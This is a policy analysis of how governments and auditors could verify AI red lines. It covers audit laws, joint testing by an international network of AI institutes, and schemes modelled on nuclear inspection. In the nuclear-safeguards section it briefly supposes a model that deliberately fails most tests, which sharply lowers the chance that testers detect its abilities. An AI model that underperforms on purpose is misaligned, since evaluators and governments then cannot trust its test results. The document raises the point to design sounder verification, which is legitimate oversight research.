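US states have so far relied more on disclosure and audits than on government testing. Illinois's SB 315 requires developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. California has addressed the supply of auditors with a registry, which can help establish who is qualified but doesn't by itself determine what they must examine. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours, but it doesn't require an annual outside audit.

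An auditor can check whether a developer followed its own framework without running the model. This differs from testing whether the model has crossed a red line. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to do ten runs on AISI's simulated network before each release, with 10 million tokens per run, and to add extra safeguards if any run succeeds. The red line is the ability to take over the network at all.

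| What happened | Audit of the framework | Test of the model with 100 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| The developer ran the ten tests, and the model can't do the task | No fault | No crossing |
| The developer ran the ten tests, and the model succeeds only with more tokens | No fault | Crossing |
| The developer skipped the tests, but the model can't do the task | Breach | No crossing |
| The developer saw a success and released the model without safeguards | Breach | Crossing |

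The second row is realistic, since no model has completed that network with fewer than 30 million tokens. In that case, an honest auditor would approve a developer whose model had crossed the line. The third row shows what an audit adds, because a developer that skips its tests may be lucky this time but not next time. An auditor can also check things that no model test reveals, such as whether managers ignored an alert.

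A developer can avoid a breach by changing its framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the December 2025 assessment, gives the example of xAI, whose draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's cyber thresholds. The final framework, which xAI published the following month, omitted them, so an auditor who checked Grok 4 against the final version would have had no threshold to apply.

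*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* also shows how little many frameworks give an auditor to check. In it, researchers from SaferAI scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them and governing the company's decisions. Each criterion gets a score from 0 to 100 per cent, with 10 for a brief mention, 25 for partial treatment and 50 for moderately detailed treatment. Vague promises such as "we may consider" score lower than firm ones. Two researchers scored the frameworks first, and two others reviewed the scores.

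Anthropic came first with 34 per cent, OpenAI had 33 and the median was 18. The scores predate Anthropic's rewrite of its framework in February 2026. A company that matched the best practice among its competitors on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so impossible standards don't fully explain the low scores. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Signatories to the Code are now asked to make someone responsible for assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) lists assurance alongside risk oversight, ownership and monitoring.

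The scores measure only what companies wrote. A company gets credit for promising an outside audit even if it then chooses an auditor with too little expertise or independence. The scores also leave out any good practices that a company never published. The researchers acknowledge both problems and conclude that outsiders can't tell these cases apart without independent audits.

California's SB 53 gives such promises some legal force, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework. But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that what counts as a violation is still legally unclear. The penalty also gives companies a reason to write less, because precise promises are easier to break. A legal minimum for the contents of a framework would reduce this incentive.

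### Independence, expertise and delay

An audit can be anything from a week of reading documents to a permanent presence inside the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels, ranging from audits of limited duration to continuous verification designed to withstand deliberate deception. METR's six days at OpenAI would probably fall near the lower end, despite the quality of its work. A law that requires an annual audit should therefore specify the level, because otherwise companies will have good reason to buy the cheapest audit.

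Critics doubt that auditors can be independent of companies that choose and pay them. When the Commission appoints its own experts, it must consider shared owners, staff or resources, and any contracts with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. The experts declare their interests, and the developer can object to them. These rules would be good for audits too, but applied strictly, they could exclude some of the most experienced evaluators. METR accepted free use of OpenAI's models, and many other specialists have worked for or with a developer.

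Such overlaps are hard to avoid because there are few specialists. SaferAI helped to write the framework of G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, and then ranked it third of twelve. The researchers disclosed this and published their reasoning for every score, so readers can check whether they were generous. SaferAI and SecureBio both belong to the weapons consortium. SecureBio also reports an earlier contract to develop biological tests for the US centre (SecureBio (2026)). If both governments rely on the same people, a mistake in their methods could affect both sets of results.

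Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told Soares that the Office should concentrate its limited staff on the few companies with the most capable models. This is the best available answer to the staff shortage, because a few thorough evaluations would reveal more than many document checks. An open letter from The Future Society and others, which Uuk summarises, calls for the EU to build its own capacity to verify companies' claims about computing power and test results. Without that capacity, the most demanding duties rest on what companies declare about themselves.

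Political pressure could also weaken enforcement. President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after it announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, and Bloomberg expects the planned proceedings to add to the tension. The Commission is independent of the developers, but it negotiates with their government. Publishing its test results would make it harder for the Commission to drop a strong case quietly.

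Delay is the hardest problem for both kinds of check. An annual audit may come months after a model's release, and the Office took more than ten weeks after its first questions to ask about specific incidents. The Office could save time by preparing its tests and contracts before it suspects anyone, then requesting access as soon as a new model appears. The European Commission's *Call for participants* invited experts to a workshop on embedded evaluations, and Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading companies. Such teams could see problems before a release, and a company could not dismiss them as it can a voluntary evaluator. But Article 92 provides for evaluations with a stated purpose, so a permanent presence would probably need the company's consent or a change in the law.

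## Joint testing between institutes and proposals for an international verifier

If the EU AI Office or a national institute announced that a company had crossed a red line, other governments would want to know whether their own testers would reach the same conclusion. Ten institutes have been practising joint tests since 2024. Their early exercises show that competent teams can easily get different scores from the same model, a problem that an international verifier would have to prevent.

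### A network that dropped "safety" from its name

Governments announced the International Network of AI Safety Institutes at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and it first met in San Francisco that November. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. China, which has several leading developers, is not a member.

The Future Society's *Safer together* (2024) gives the network's original mission as "to promote the safe, secure, and trustworthy development of AI". In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to the members' long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. *Global AI safety network latest to drop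 ‘safety’ from name* (Hersey and Yoo, 2025) presents the change as part of a wider trend.

The new name fits the network, which studies how to test models and has warned readers not to treat its exercises as findings that a model is unsafe or fit for release. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from February 2026, reports that members agreed evaluations should be transparent, repeatable in principle and accompanied by estimates of uncertainty. They had not settled whether evaluations should use risk models, so they had no common way to decide what score would indicate danger.

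The network completed its first guidance on good practice in time for a meeting in Seoul in 2026. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises the guidance, which covers how outside evaluators should choose benchmarks, get the best performance from a model and make results comparable.

### The same model with different scores

In the pilot exercise, teams from the US, the UK and Singapore tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, in October and November 2024. They deliberately chose easy public benchmarks because they wanted to practise the procedure. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) published these scores:

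| Institute | School maths (GSM8K), correct answers | Reading (SQuAD2.0), F1 score | Prompting for the reading test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2% (89.9% before correction) | 77.5 | Four examples, basic instructions |
| UK | 94.8% ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | No examples, basic instructions |
| US | 96.4% ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 | No examples, step-by-step reasoning, detailed instructions |

On the maths test, all three teams gave the model eight worked examples. The American and Singaporean teams used the same eight, but their first scores were 6.5 points apart. The teams shared their code and logs, read the transcripts together and traced the differences to their settings for how the software extracted the model's final answer and how long an answer could be. If the red line had been 92 per cent, the Singaporean team would at first have cleared a model that the American team found to be over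 the line.

A small difference remained after the corrections. The margins in the table match the standard error for GSM8K's 1,319 test questions. For the UK this is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.948\times0.052}{1{,}319}}\approx0.006$$

or 0.6 percentage points. If we treat the two sets of answers as independent, the remaining gap of 1.6 points between the UK and the US is about two standard errors. It could be chance, or the methods may still have differed slightly.

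In the reading test, the two teams deliberately prompted the model differently. The American team spent extra time improving its prompt and got an F1 score 9.4 points higher than the British team's. F1 combines how much of the model's answer is correct with how much of the correct answer the model gives. If the threshold were 80, only the American team would report a crossing. For a limit on capability, that team would be right, because it did more to draw out what the model can do. For a rule about how the model treats ordinary users, the basic prompt might be more representative.

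### Disagreements between graders, and broken tasks

The second exercise, in February 2025, examined whether safeguards work equally well in ten languages. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report in *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* that members translated more than 6,000 prompts about crime, privacy and other harms. Singapore gave them to two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, and a third model graded the answers. Human graders disagreed with this automated grader on 18.9 per cent of the Japanese answers, 15.0 per cent of the Telugu ones and 10.6 per cent of the Mandarin ones. The most common disagreement arose when an answer began with a warning but then gave harmful information, and the automated grader accepted it because of the warning.

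Differences in national law also affected the grading. Canadian staff judged the Cantonese answers by Canadian law, under which the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* expired in 2016, so a prompt meant to test for copyright infringement did not test for it. A red line that depends on whether an act is legal would have the same problem across countries.

The UK led a separate set of cyber tests. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that agreeing on a common test format in advance saved time the teams might otherwise have spent reconciling their results.

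The third exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents and involved nine members, but not the US. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Singapore led tests on fraud and leaks of private information, with 156 tasks in each of nine languages. One agent behaved safely in about 46 per cent of tasks on average, and the other in 23 per cent. Human graders disagreed with one automated grader on 15 to 36 per cent of tasks, depending on the language, and with the other on 23 to 41 per cent. A difference of two percentage points between languages is about three tasks, so the choice of grader could easily affect the results more than the language does.

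Some agents seemed safe only because they were incompetent. In Farsi, they often began a harmful task but couldn't finish it because they failed to operate the translated tools. The Canadian team therefore expected models to become less safe in Farsi as they became more capable.

For the cyber part of the exercise, the UK, Australia and the EU AI Office ran 119 hacking tasks on two open models. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) confirms the Office's role in these tests. Searches of the transcripts found signs of faults in the test environment in 13 per cent of one model's failed attempts and 40 per cent of the other's. The instructions for one task gave a file's name as "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", and this mistake caused four of ten attempts to fail.

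The account of the exercise is inconsistent about which model's score fell at a higher "temperature", a setting that makes a model's output more random. It is Model E in the statistical analysis but Model F in the list of key findings. A second team with the logs could settle this quickly.

Good settings can also become outdated. Doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million hardly helped the models of 2025, but AISI later found that newer models made good use of much larger budgets. If an agreement had fixed the earlier limit, tests under it would have underestimated the newer models.

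### Why a shared finding has to be repeatable

Two institutes can disagree by chance even if they do everything the same way. Suppose a model takes over a simulated network in 30 per cent of attempts, and the red line is 25 per cent. With ten runs, an institute reports a crossing if it sees at least three successes, which happens about 62 per cent of the time. The chance that two such institutes reach different verdicts is

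$$2\times0.617\times0.383\approx0.47$$

It falls to about 20 per cent with 100 runs each, and to about 5 per cent with 300. Combining the runs would be better than counting the institutes' verdicts as votes, but the institutes can only combine them if they used the same model, tools and token budget.

A developer accused of crossing a red line will also look for mistakes in the test, such as Singapore's original software settings. If another institute can repeat the test, it can show whether the result depended on such a mistake. But repetition doesn't catch errors that the institutes share. Three institutes that all used the task with the wrong filename would have agreed on a score that was too low, so somebody also has to read the transcripts and inspect the task.

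The joint exercises gave most members little practice at repeating a test. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, examined published records of what each institute did and found that the leading institutes ran the models in all three exercises. Kenya wrote new fraud tasks for the third, but the records don't show that Kenya or Canada ran a model in any of the exercises. The members may have chosen this division of work. But when several countries grade one institute's transcripts, their agreement confirms the grading but not the run that produced the transcripts. Australia and Japan provided a better check in the second exercise by running some of the language tests themselves.

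Adan and colleagues found no published joint exercise after the third. Most of the models in the three exercises were open, so the network has had little practice sharing access to a closed model. Closed models would be harder to share, as the reported American request to withhold new models from AISI showed. Dangerous test questions are also hard to share. Canada's institute favours as much transparency as possible, but would withhold details that could help someone make a weapon or let developers train on the questions. Other institutes could then repeat the test only if their staff were cleared to see those details.

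### Proposals for an international verifier

The Global Call proposes an independent body to oversee its red lines. *Safer together* more modestly proposes a permanent secretariat for the network. Members could take turns running it, base it in one country or place it within an organisation such as the UN or the OECD. The last option would give it legal protection and wider legitimacy, but might make it slower and complicate its work with companies. Under the same proposal, members could also recognise one another's tests, which would save developers from repeating them. The accuracy of each test would then matter more, because one institute's mistake could clear a model in ten jurisdictions.

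A secretariat could coordinate tests, but it would need further powers to inspect a developer that didn't cooperate. *AI Safety Institutes*, another post on the OECD's AI policy website, lists obstacles to sharing even voluntary results: commercial secrets, national security, different legal mandates and unequal technical skills.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) considers how states could check rules on large-scale AI without exposing each other's secrets. It describes six largely independent approaches. One uses security features inside AI chips, two use monitoring devices attached to chips, and three rely on people, for instance through whistleblower programmes. Much of the technology doesn't exist yet or still needs hard testing. The main methods would suit different red lines:

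| Method | What it could check | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of chips | A limit on the size of a training run | What the finished model can do |
| Inspection of data centres and records | A ban on undeclared training, or a limit on the pace of AI research | Sites and records that nobody declared |
| Protected access to a model | A limit on capability, such as taking over a network | Models that the developer hides |
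| Whistleblowers and interviews | A ban on a use, or a hidden project | Anything that staff don't know or won't report |

Chip monitoring works because large training runs need a lot of hardware for a long time. Suppose a developer uses 10,000 chips for 90 days. Each can do 10^15 operations a second, and the run uses 40 per cent of that capacity. The total number of operations is

$$10{,}000\times10^{15}\times0.4\times(90\times86{,}400)\approx3.1\times10^{25}$$

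This is about three times the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities. A developer could do the same work with 2,000 chips in 450 days, so inspectors would have to add up chip use over time and across sites.

Inspectors would also need to check that the developer had done the work it declared. The developer could save copies of its model at regular intervals during training, and inspectors could choose some intervals at random, rerun them and compare the results. If the developer had falsified a tenth of the intervals, 22 checks would have about a 90 per cent chance of including at least one falsified interval. These checks would not detect training on chips that the inspectors didn't know existed, so inspectors would need records of chip sales as well.

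Even perfect monitoring of training would show only how much computation a developer had used. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, a developer that stayed within a fixed limit could still get nine times as much out of the same computation after two years. Attackers can also adapt an existing open model with relatively few chips. Institutes can therefore use chip monitoring to decide which models to test, but not as a substitute for testing them.

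Protected access would let rival states test a model without seeing its weights. An inspector could load secret questions onto a sealed computer, the developer could load the model, and only an agreed result would come out. But releasing only a score is risky, because people in the joint exercises found the misnamed file by reading transcripts. A sealed system would therefore need to let trusted reviewers read at least a sample of the transcripts, and the two states would have to agree on the reviewers.

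### What nuclear inspectors have

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons. Its safeguards glossary defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount that might be enough to make a bomb, which is 8 kg for plutonium. The agency also sets a target probability of detecting a diversion and a time limit for detecting it. The limit, one month for separated plutonium, is related to how quickly a state could turn the material into a weapon.

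| Nuclear safeguards | Possible counterpart for cyberattack | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Significant quantity | A success rate on an agreed set of defended networks | An agreed link between the score and real damage |
| Detection probability | The chance that a test finds an ability the model has | Confidence that the model is trying and has good enough tools |
| Time limit | A deadline for finding the ability before anyone can use it | An estimate of how soon a developer or thief could use the model |
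| Accounts of material | A list of models, copies and chips | A duty to declare all of them to an international body |

The detection probability is easy to calculate if we assume that a model doesn't deliberately fail and that its abilities are fixed. If governments decided that a 1 per cent success rate on a standard network was significant, 230 runs would give a tester a 90 per cent chance of seeing at least one success from a model at that level. But if the model deliberately failed nine times out of ten, the chance would fall to about 21 per cent. A model may also acquire a dangerous ability when its user adds software or a larger token budget. Neither problem arises with plutonium, because its quantity doesn't change when an inspector weighs it or when someone buys better tools.

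A one-month time limit may also be too long if the model can already do serious harm. A state needs time to make separated plutonium into a weapon, but a finished model can start an attack as soon as somebody runs it. Inspectors would therefore have to test saved copies of the model during training.

Setting the nuclear figures took judgement as well as physics. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium, less than the IAEA's significant quantity, which allows for losses during manufacture. Governments could likewise agree on an imperfect AI threshold and revise it. But they would first need an agreed risk model, a standard test and a right of inspection.

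### Where governments stand at the end of 2026

With weeks left before the Global Call's end-of-2026 deadline, governments don't appear to have agreed on a list of red lines or on an international body to check them, and they almost certainly won't agree on either in time.

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts are to summarise existing research without prescribing policy, and their work excludes military uses. They could help governments agree on the evidence behind a threshold, but their job doesn't include testing models or inspecting developers.

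After President Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in September 2026, the US announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, according to Axios. The next exchange was due by November. A direct channel could help if agents from one country attacked a company in the other, since the Hugging Face case showed how long it can take to identify the agents responsible. But neither arrangement, as announced, lets one country inspect the other's developers.

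### The case against an international verifier

Some sceptics, including several researchers Field and colleagues interviewed, think it is too early to draw red lines. Many benchmarks are useful only for a short time, which supports their view. An agreement with a fixed review date would reduce this problem, because governments could replace tests that had become too easy. Governments can also practise joint testing before they agree on any limit, as in the pilot that used school maths.

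Other critics consider verification unworkable because a determined state could hide chips, models or people. No single method is likely to prevent this, but several together might make cheating risky. If each of six independent methods had a 30 per cent chance of catching a violation, the chance that at least one would succeed is

$$1-0.7^6\approx0.88$$

The methods may not be fully independent, since a state that hides a data centre defeats several of them at once. Using more methods also produces more false alarms. If each of the six raised a false alarm in 2 per cent of inspections of an honest state, about 11 per cent of those inspections would produce at least one. A verifier would therefore need a way to investigate alarms privately before it accused anyone.

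The most serious objection is that China is outside the network, so members could restrain their own developers while Chinese developers carried on. That is a good reason to include China in any binding agreement, but members can already test Chinese models with open weights, as AISI and its American counterpart did with Kimi K3. They can't test models that Chinese companies keep private, and Chinese testers can't test unreleased American ones. To test these models, each side would have to let the other's inspectors in, or both would have to trust a third party to do the testing.
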